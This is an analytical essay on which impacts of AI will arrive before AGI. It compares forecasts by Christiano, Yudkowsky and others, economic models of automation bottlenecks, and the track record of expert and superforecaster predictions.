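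The position has since moved a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and describe the present as a turbulent period that will require dramatic institutional change. They still think that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of transformation. They also take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously enough to test it. They report that when leading AI agents were set to do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

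If they are right, the period before AGI could be very long, at least under the economic definition. As AI automates a task, the task's price falls and people move to other work, so the list of economically valuable tasks keeps changing. AGI in that sense gets further away as AI advances, and almost all of AI's effects on society over the coming decades would count as early impacts.

### What each view predicts

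| View | World output before AGI | What people would see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Steadily more valuable AI in many industries, with trillions of dollars invested | Overwhelmingly powerful AI after years of ordinary growth |
| Yudkowsky | Stays close to its usual path | Impressive tools, mostly where regulation is light | Growth of 10% in a year, clearly because AI is everywhere |
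| Narayanan and Kapoor | Rises gradually, at different times in different sectors | Capabilities well ahead of dependable products and reorganised workplaces | AI automating much of the economy at about the same time |

Ordinary growth in 2026 fits all three views if Christiano's explosive growth is still some years off. Growth figures may not separate the views until very late, and they can't support Yudkowsky's over the others until it is too late to matter. Christiano repeatedly complained about this, offered bets, and asked what Yudkowsky's view ruled out in the meantime, but the two found few disagreements they could settle.

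One they did find was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the terms, which covered the contests from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard in that time at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability Christiano had. Someone who had thought their views equally likely, and who treated the bet as a fair test of them, should therefore have come to favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one.

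The IMO result was only a partial test. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might come well before any massive economic effect. The result was a reason to expect fast progress in mathematics, but it was almost no evidence of how quickly hospitals, ministries or factories would change.

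Forethought's view is closer to Christiano's. It argues that technology rarely advances in large jumps, that the usual stories about AI leaping past everything else are unconvincing, and that today's systems already seem close to the kind that could cause important changes. I find this persuasive as a case for some early impacts. It doesn't establish that world output will double in four years, but preparing for early impacts doesn't depend on that. For example, a change in who can attack a power grid matters a great deal to a government, even in a year when the economy grows by 3%.

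### From a capability to an impact

Forethought's five questions about each possible change, on capabilities, investment, adoption time, related technologies and deliberate effort, fit into a simple model:

impact date = capability date + delay

An impact comes before AGI if its capability date plus its delay is earlier than the date of AGI. The capability date depends mostly on which capabilities the change needs and how much is invested in it. The capability dates of related technologies are linked. For example, if automated drug laboratories need reliable robots, their capability date can't be earlier than that of the robots. The delay is the time it takes to refine, deploy and adopt the technology, and political resistance lengthens it. Deliberate effort can change either the capability date or the delay.

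In a hypothetical example, impact X is a shift of most medical diagnosis to AI, which is technically possible in 2026 but needs six years of trials, new insurance rules and retraining. Impact Y is a new kind of automated cyberattack, which becomes possible in 2028 and spreads within a year.

| Impact | Possible from | Delay | Felt in | Before AGI in 2030? | Before AGI in 2034? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
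| X | 2026 | 6 years | 2032 | No | Yes |
| Y | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 | Yes | Yes |

X becomes possible two years before Y, but its delay is five years longer, so Y arrives three years before X. A list of AI capabilities in the order they appeared would put the two impacts in the wrong order. Forecasts that rank impacts by technical difficulty alone will tend to put medicine, law and education too early compared with computer security.

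Which impacts come before AGI depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2030, planners should expect Y to have already happened and people to still be arguing about X. If it arrives in 2034, hospitals will have had two years to get used to X. So research on the order of impacts can't replace research on timelines. Someone who thinks 2030 and 2034 are equally likely should give X an even chance of coming before AGI and plan for both cases.

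The model leaves out two complications. Most impacts build up gradually, so the date of each depends on the threshold chosen. The delay between a capability and its impact can also be negative, because people act on what they expect. Christiano thought trillions of dollars might go into AI largely in the hope of future profit, and spending of that size changes an economy before the capability that justifies it exists. Governments could also start an arms race over capabilities they only expect.

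### What could shorten the interval

The example treats the date of AGI and the delays as fixed, but AI could change both. If AI takes over part of AI research, later capabilities come sooner, while people still adopt them at the old speed.

Suppose research becomes *s* times as fast at the start of 2027, when, at the previous pace, Y would be possible in one year and AGI would arrive in three. Y then becomes possible after 1/*s* years and AGI arrives after 3/*s* years, but Y still needs a full year to spread. Y therefore comes first only if 1/*s* + 1 is less than 3/*s*, that is, if *s* is below 2. At double speed, both arrive in the middle of 2028. At triple speed, AGI arrives at the start of 2028, four months before Y, and neither impact comes before it.

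The essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a scenario in which early coding assistants do 1% of the work of creating a new AI, and later systems do 2%, 5% and eventually 50%. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would run twice as fast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revisit any assumption that AGI is far off once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

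Even Christiano's slow takeoff becomes fast towards the end. He imagined the pace of AI research doubling after a year, then after six months, then after three. If that pattern continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, explains that real systems run into frictions long before that, so their growth slows and follows an S-curve. Nobody knows at what point the frictions will start, since the automation of AI research has only just begun. Some expect them late. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reported that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. If it does, both X and Y would come too late to be early impacts.

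AI could also speed up its own adoption, so that more of its impacts come before AGI. Forethought notes that a new tool spreads quickly if it runs on a platform people already have, as spam filters did inside email. AI assistants may increasingly choose software for their users and handle the switch to it. Some technologies also need few direct users to have wide effects. If journalists consulted automated forecasts, their readers would benefit without adopting anything, much as most people rely on weather satellites without thinking about them.

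Falling costs also help. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. At that rate, almost any organisation could afford today's AI abilities, even if the best models stopped improving. Lower costs would not shorten delays caused by the law or by the time it takes to see whether a patient recovers.

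These savings will be uneven, which can change the order. In the example, X has five years of adoption left at the start of 2027. If AI tripled the speed of that work without speeding up Y, X would be complete by about September 2028, about four months before Y. Medical diagnosis is unlikely to speed up this much while trials take as long as they do now. Kapoor and colleagues argue for working on shortening the trials too, for instance by finding out what stops researchers from testing more drugs in computer simulations and by rethinking how regulators approve drugs.

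## Whether research or ordinary work is automated first

For planners, the most important dispute about early impacts is whether AI will automate research or ordinary work first. If research comes first, events will probably be closer to Forethought's silent path. If ordinary work comes first, they will be closer to its turbocharged economy, with years of visible disruption before AGI.

Leaders of AI companies have mostly described research as the main way AI will benefit people. Three of the five benefits Dario Amodei of Anthropic listed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* come through research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked of curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks AI may spread through the whole economy as the transistor did, but he still expects its largest effect to be on science. These claims are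 more about where the benefits lie than about their order, but they suggest a picture in which AI automates science first and then everything else.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that this view is very likely wrong. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they predicted that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research, and that ordinary jobs would still matter more to the economy than research after that.

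### Epoch's case for ordinary work

Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity, the output of an hour's work, grew by about 1.9% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of that to research and development (R&D) paid for by private firms. Public research makes up only about a quarter of American R&D spending, but more of its benefit reaches other people, and Epoch AI credits it with another 0.2 points. Together, private and public research account for roughly 20% of productivity growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment to work with. Much of the rest came from better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

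These shares probably understate research's contribution to growth. In the standard Solow growth model, firms buy more equipment partly because better technology makes it worth buying, so some capital deepening is a delayed effect of research. If labour's share of output is 0.6, the long-run contribution of R&D rises from 0.4 points to 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. That raises its share of productivity growth from 20% to 35%, though most growth would still have other causes.

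The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so an AI that could do both would have a much bigger market outside research. Epoch AI estimates that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of 1% more R&D. If those ratios held for large changes, ten times as much labour would roughly quadruple output, while ten times as much R&D would raise it by about a third. And a firm has less reason to use its AI for research because much of the benefit goes to other firms and their customers.

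Erdil and Barnett accept that an AI that did nothing but research would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. But they argue that its owners could do even better by putting it to work elsewhere.

If research consisted mainly of thinking, AI might take it over early, despite the smaller market. To test whether it does, Epoch AI assessed 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists. It judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only 6 of them, including writing papers, applying for grants and advising doctors. The other 8 include handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. Of the five most important tasks, only one needs reasoning alone. The labels are guesses, and some are debatable. For example, planning and directing studies is labeled as needing more than reasoning, although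 much of the planning happens at a desk. Epoch then had GPT-4.5, a language model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again found that much of the work needed physical presence or complex use of computers.

Erdil and Barnett infer that by the time an AI can do a researcher's whole job, AI will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. They expect several disruptive waves of automation across ordinary occupations, followed by a large acceleration in science. They also expect public opinion to change profoundly during those waves.

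### How a bottleneck limits the gain

AI research is the hardest case for this argument, because automating it could set off an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more automated researchers, which would find even better algorithms. Epoch AI thought this loop was about as likely as not to sustain itself if it needed only researchers' effort. But researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Computing power for experiments and software efficiency have both grown about three to four times a year, which suggests that more computing power helps make software more efficient. If AI speeds up only the thinking, the supply of chips may soon limit progress.

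How soon depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, production needs the inputs in fixed proportions. At one or above, enough of one input can make up for almost any shortage of the other. Suppose that a job has two equally important tasks, that AI does one and people do the other, and that the elasticity is 0.5. Output is then

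output = 1 ÷ (0.5/A + 0.5/H)

where A is the AI input and H the human input. With both at 1, output is 1. Raising A to 10 gives 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Raising it to 100 gives 1.98, and no increase in A takes output past 2, because the human half of the job still takes as long as it did. If H stands for experiments instead of people, the same ceiling applies to AI research.

The ceiling rises as AI takes over more of the job:

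| Share of the job that still needs people | Output when A is 10 | Output when A is 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

A second tenfold improvement in AI adds little to output when people still do half the job, but multiplies it by more than five when they do only 1%. Output can therefore grow modestly for a long time and then accelerate sharply, even if AI improves steadily.

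Programmers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a program runs faster. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) use it to argue that even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts of research that suit AI might speed up the whole only a little. Medical scientists would gain little too. If their 14 tasks each took the same amount of time and AI did the 6 reasoning tasks instantly, the whole job would go 1.75 times as fast (14 ÷ 8).

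The formula holds the human input fixed, so it underestimates output if people can move between tasks. If the people AI replaced moved to the remaining task and doubled H, output with A at 10 would be 3.3 instead of 1.8. But people can't always move so easily, since a programmer can't retrain as a virologist in a month.

The results depend heavily on the elasticity. Economists have estimated it at 0.7 between labour and equipment in American manufacturing. With two equally important inputs, that would raise the ceiling from 2 to about 5. Epoch AI says an elasticity of 0.7 would stop the feedback loop before software became ten times as efficient, but that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. If the true figure is one or more, there is no ceiling.

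### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, apply the same logic to everything an economy produces. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slowest tasks "weak links", because total output depends on them however well the rest goes. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

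(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With *s* and σ both at 0.5, this gives 2, the same ceiling as before.

Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so infinite software would add only about 2% to output if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would add less than 1%. They put cognitive labour at about a third of output. At their preferred σ, automating all of it with infinite productivity would add about 19%, and doing the same for 95% of the economy would make output only about 3.6 times as large. These figures leave out whatever displaced workers go on to produce, and they are sensitive to σ. At 0.75, automating cognitive labour would more than triple output.

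The authors base their choice of a low σ on their reading of the past. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth in efficiency came from handing more tasks to machines, and without new automation after 1950, private business would have lost 87% of that growth. To measure how many tasks machines had taken over, the authors had ChatGPT list each industry's essential tasks and estimate when machines began doing them, a step they call heroic. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

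Jones and Tonetti simulate the future under two assumptions. If AI continues historical patterns, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth nears 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, incomes in this fast case become infinite before 2060, at which point the model no longer describes anything real. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk given in May, Jones (2026) raised the fast case's growth figure for 2040 to 13%. The fast case already looks too early, because it begins in 2020 with growth above 4% a year and actual growth has stayed ordinary.

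The simulations can't show whether research or ordinary work will be automated first, because in the model ideas are made from the same goods as everything else, so a single process automates both at once. The model does suggest that either kind of automation will add little to measured growth until it is nearly complete.

The main disagreement is over how long that takes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the difference in views between economists and people in AI to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the model but argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring old buildings, running kindergarten classes and caring for confused dementia patients at night for at least several more decades.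 Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, with the remaining limits being things like energy. The two forecasts differ mainly over how soon robots can do this work, and neither economic theory nor progress in language models can settle that.

Weak links are also a problem for Epoch's order, because ordinary jobs have them too. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. If varied tasks protect medical scientists from early automation, they also protect radiologists.

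### Objections to Epoch's order

Research may matter more strategically even if ordinary work is worth more economically. A country that automated only chip design, weapons research and computer security might add little to its national income but gain much more power over its rivals. Governments that feared falling behind might therefore automate those fields first, even if their payrolls are small. Better health is another benefit that growth figures largely leave out. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises Jones's work, suggests that several more decades of healthy life could matter more to people than any effect on growth.

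Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since someone who wants to cause harm only has to break one link. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering might add only 2% to national output, but it might also help a criminal bring down the financial system or break into a virology laboratory. This is another reason to expect AI to affect security before it greatly affects growth.

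Another objection is that AI companies may choose to automate their own research first. They employ some of the most expensive workers in the world, so they have a strong reason to replace or assist them while capable AI is still scarce and costly to run. They also understand the work and have years of records of their own code and experiments to train AI on. Mistakes do less harm in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for a hundred bad ones. Epoch's point that firms keep only part of the benefit of their research also applies less to AI companies, since they can use an improvement in their own models before any rival learns of it.

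The word "research" also covers very different kinds of work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that much AI research comes down to software engineering. Medical science, by contrast, needs someone to prepare tissue samples. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) finds that the survey of occupations Erdil and Barnett used is too coarse for AI research. The first task the survey lists for the closest occupation is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an engineer does. The Epoch project instead divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far AI has automated each, from not at all to almost entirely.

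The researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, with coding automated first. On their view, AI could speed up research a great deal long before it could do a researcher's whole job. Epoch's argument is about when AI could do the whole job, so it can be correct and still leave out the earlier speedup, which is more important.

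### How the predicted order has fared

Mathematics has not followed Epoch's order. AI helped settle several famous open problems in 2026, while the economy was still growing at an ordinary rate. The world spends very little on mathematicians' salaries, so an order based on market size would have put mathematics near the end. But mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can check many of their answers, which makes it easy to train a model on the work. So far, ease of training has been a better guide to the order of automation than how much employers would pay for the work.

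Coding is harder to count for either side, because software engineering is both an ordinary, well-paid office job and much of the daily work of AI research. In May 2026, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that AI had automated coding, a major component of AI research. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in the claim, but Epoch's two authors had made a similar bet with their own careers. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) asked what it would take to replace programmers completely. Their company, Mechanize, builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies train models. It started with software engineering and aims eventually to automate all valuable work.

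The strongest evidence against Epoch's order comes from an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Erdil and Barnett had expected progress to come mainly from more computing power, and had pointed out that coding tools had so far brought research only marginal benefits. That was a fair description when they wrote it, but it is no longer true of Anthropic. An uncertain estimate for one company is weak evidence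 for a general rule, but no large wave of automation in ordinary jobs preceded the acceleration.

Epoch's prediction about the complete automation of research still stands. In November 2026, the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute described agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, and sometimes propose and test ideas of their own. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one, and the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain. The models are closer to automating ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave them tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, and they met about two-thirds of the requirements.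 The two scores measure different things, but they fit the idea that original research will be among the last parts of office work to be automated.

Laboratory science has stayed closest to what Epoch predicted. A model can now suggest an experiment far faster than anyone can carry it out, because somebody still has to grow the cells and wait for the result. Even Bayesian Investor sees ordinary hardware engineering as the main constraint on robots. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a related complaint, that predictions that automated research will produce nanotechnology and fast spacecraft often rest only on AI getting smarter, with little analysis of how hard these are to build. Planners should therefore expect AI to change mathematics, software and AI research itself some years before it transforms medicine or materials, even though all of these are research.

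The date of AGI depends more on whether AI research continues to accelerate. A doubling in speed is compatible with strong bottlenecks, since half the work could still depend on people or computing power. The next doubling would be more informative, because in the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, research could go four times as fast only if at most a quarter of it still depended on people and computing power whose supply had not grown.

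## What expert surveys and forecasting panels predicted

Theory doesn't settle the order of AI impacts, so planners often rely on what informed people expect. Survey organisers have rarely asked about the order directly. They usually ask for the date or probability of one milestone at a time, so readers have to infer the order from the answers.

### Four efforts to collect forecasts

The oldest of the main efforts is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. It goes to researchers who have published at leading AI venues, 2,778 of whom replied in October 2023 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). For each milestone, respondents give three years, each with a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's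 answers and combine the curves into one, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Both steps take judgement, and the combined curve may reach 50% in a year that no respondent gave.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

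The same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to continue it through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who make forecasts every month: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part.

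In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast growth, employment and inequality in the United States for 2030 and 2050. Respondents first made forecasts with everything taken into account, then made them again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches the cost and reliability of people today.

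### The order that the medians imply

The table lists the median dates in order. The LEAP date for a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, is interpolated. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040, which implies a 50% chance by about 2037.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Median date | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
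| 33% on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 2030 | Passed by the end of 2025 |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2030 | Just over three hours in May 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or gives substantial help | LEAP experts, 2025 | About 2037 | Happened in 2026 |
| Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | Not reached |
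| AGI, strictly defined | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050 | Not reached |
| AI solves a long-standing mathematical problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Happened in 2026 |
| Every occupation fully automatable | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 | Not reached |

Other LEAP forecasts cover the early part of the sequence. By 2030, the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American working hours, use 7% of the country's electricity and provide daily companionship to 15% of adults. Self-driving cars would carry 20% of ride-hailing trips, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. White-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued. In 2040, AI-discovered drugs would make up a quarter of the sales of newly approved drugs. So the experts expected widespread use and heavy investment first, then excellent software, then great mathematics and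 new medicines, and AGI well after that.

The researchers' dates are a poor guide to order because they depend so much on wording. Sarma and colleagues point out that the median date for full automation of labour was more than 69 years after the median for machines that beat people at every task. An occupation is a set of tasks, so such machines should be able to do every occupation. The date for beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast date for a famous mathematical proof is also seven years later than the one for machines that can do everything better than people. These two dates come from surveys a year apart, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but their order is too unreliable to plan around.

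The panel's AGI date also needs careful interpretation because it is conditional and uses a strict definition. In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists considered a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is much harder to achieve than the economic definition of AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen moves the even-odds date to about 2057. On these forecasts, there are decades in which early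 impacts can occur before AGI.

Even consistent median dates give little information about how likely milestones are to arrive in that order. Suppose forecasters put milestone A at 2030 and milestone B at 2033, and the error on each date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight years. If the errors are unrelated, A has only about a 60% chance of coming first. If both dates depend mainly on the general pace of AI, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chance rises to about 80%. Kokotajlo's button for random futures was based on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. A survey that collects the two dates separately cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth. The easiest remedy would be to ask people which milestone they expect first.

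### What came early and what did not

The largest error was in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with the company's models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, on 20 November 2026. The December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers had predicted such a result for 2054, 28 years later (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). LEAP's experts had given it a 10% chance by 2027, and Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, had given it 7%.

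The experts also seem to have put mathematics and software in the wrong order. They expected AI to manage eight-hour programming tasks about seven years before it helped to solve a Millennium Prize problem. METR measures progress on such tasks with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the longest time horizon in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, and in October Todd thought a personal forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track. The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was therefore probably solved before AI could reliably complete eight-hour programming tasks.

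Forecasters also underestimated the speed of AI progress in software, though their larger mistake was about the order of impacts. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected a top score of 14% on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed, and Todd puts the score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The jump was real but smaller than it looked because, as one reader pointed out, the test then had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them.

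The time-horizon forecasts went out of date even faster. During Wave 8, the median expert forecast for the end of 2026 rose from 1.5 hours at 80% success when the survey opened to 3.4 hours. METR's measurement of an Anthropic model, published three days before the survey closed, accounted for more than four-fifths of that rise.

Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (current revenue projected over a full year) to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd reports that it had already reached $100 billion in July. Forecasts of AI use at work were closer to the outcome. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

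Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Todd ranks the leaders of AI companies as the best forecasters on the whole, because events they promised within six months usually happened within six to eighteen months. Exceptions include Elon Musk's claim in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025.

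Epoch AI scored the forecasts of a different group, the 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey about 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they seemed the most likely group to overestimate AI progress.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
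| Real programming faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional computer security contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were accurate on most of the tests, but their forecast for computer security was 20 points too low. They made a similar mistake about weapons, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. A model could meet that threshold either by inventing a truly new threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters had argued that a model could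 not do the first. They also doubted that it could do the second, and were wrong about that.

The 2022 forecasts underestimated AI progress. The tournament's AI questions covered the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal and three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). On average, superforecasters gave the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad medal, which AI won in July 2025, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%. Models have since gone far beyond that level, scoring 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, a result Todd had not expected until about 2030.

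By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and specialists 60 times as much.

### Why some forecasts failed and others did not

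Forecasters seem to have estimated when AI would be able to do a task from how hard the task is for people. By that measure, a problem mathematicians have failed to solve since 1859 sounds much harder than a day of programming. But it is easier to train a model on proofs than on ordinary programming work, which involves unclear instructions and old code written by other people. Todd admits expecting a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

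Part of the remaining error came from misjudging growth. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, so they were too low when the new one continued. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Similarly, many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. Even with the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

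The error on computer security had another source. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found that some had ignored the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well at such contests might also be good at real attacks, so their forecasts reflected the companies' behaviour as well as the technology. The error matters for the order of impacts because cyberattacks need little time to spread once models are capable of them. Anyone who expects the capability too late and also overlooks this short delay will underestimate even more how soon attacks could spread.

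Forecasters deserve less credit than it may seem for being right about GDP and employment, because these figures move slowly and anyone who assumed they would carry on as before would also have been right. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The results so far don't show whether forecasters who were right about GDP understood how slowly economies adopt technology or just assumed that nothing would happen. Even $100 billion of AI revenue is only about 0.3% of the American economy, so revenue could be far above expectations for years before growth figures showed it.

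The climate results suggest that forecasters are not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines need sites, equipment and paying customers, and forecasters expected these to be in place sooner than they were. Forecasts for robots and new materials could prove too optimistic for the same reason. One tournament cannot establish this, particularly as enthusiasm for green technology was high in 2022, but the results fit the theory that physical work will slow AI's impact.

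If these errors persist, correcting for them can change the order of the predicted impacts. Suppose that a survey in 2026 puts a purely digital impact in 2034 and an institutional one, such as a reform of medical licensing, in 2031. If digital milestones take half as long as people expect, the digital impact arrives in 2030, a year before the reform. Shortening every forecast by the same proportion would have kept the wrong order. The figure of one half is a guess. It is cautious for tests, since AI systems took weeks, not five years, to reach the LiveCodeBench Pro score that LEAP experts forecast for 2030. But it may overstate the speed of impacts that depend on customers.

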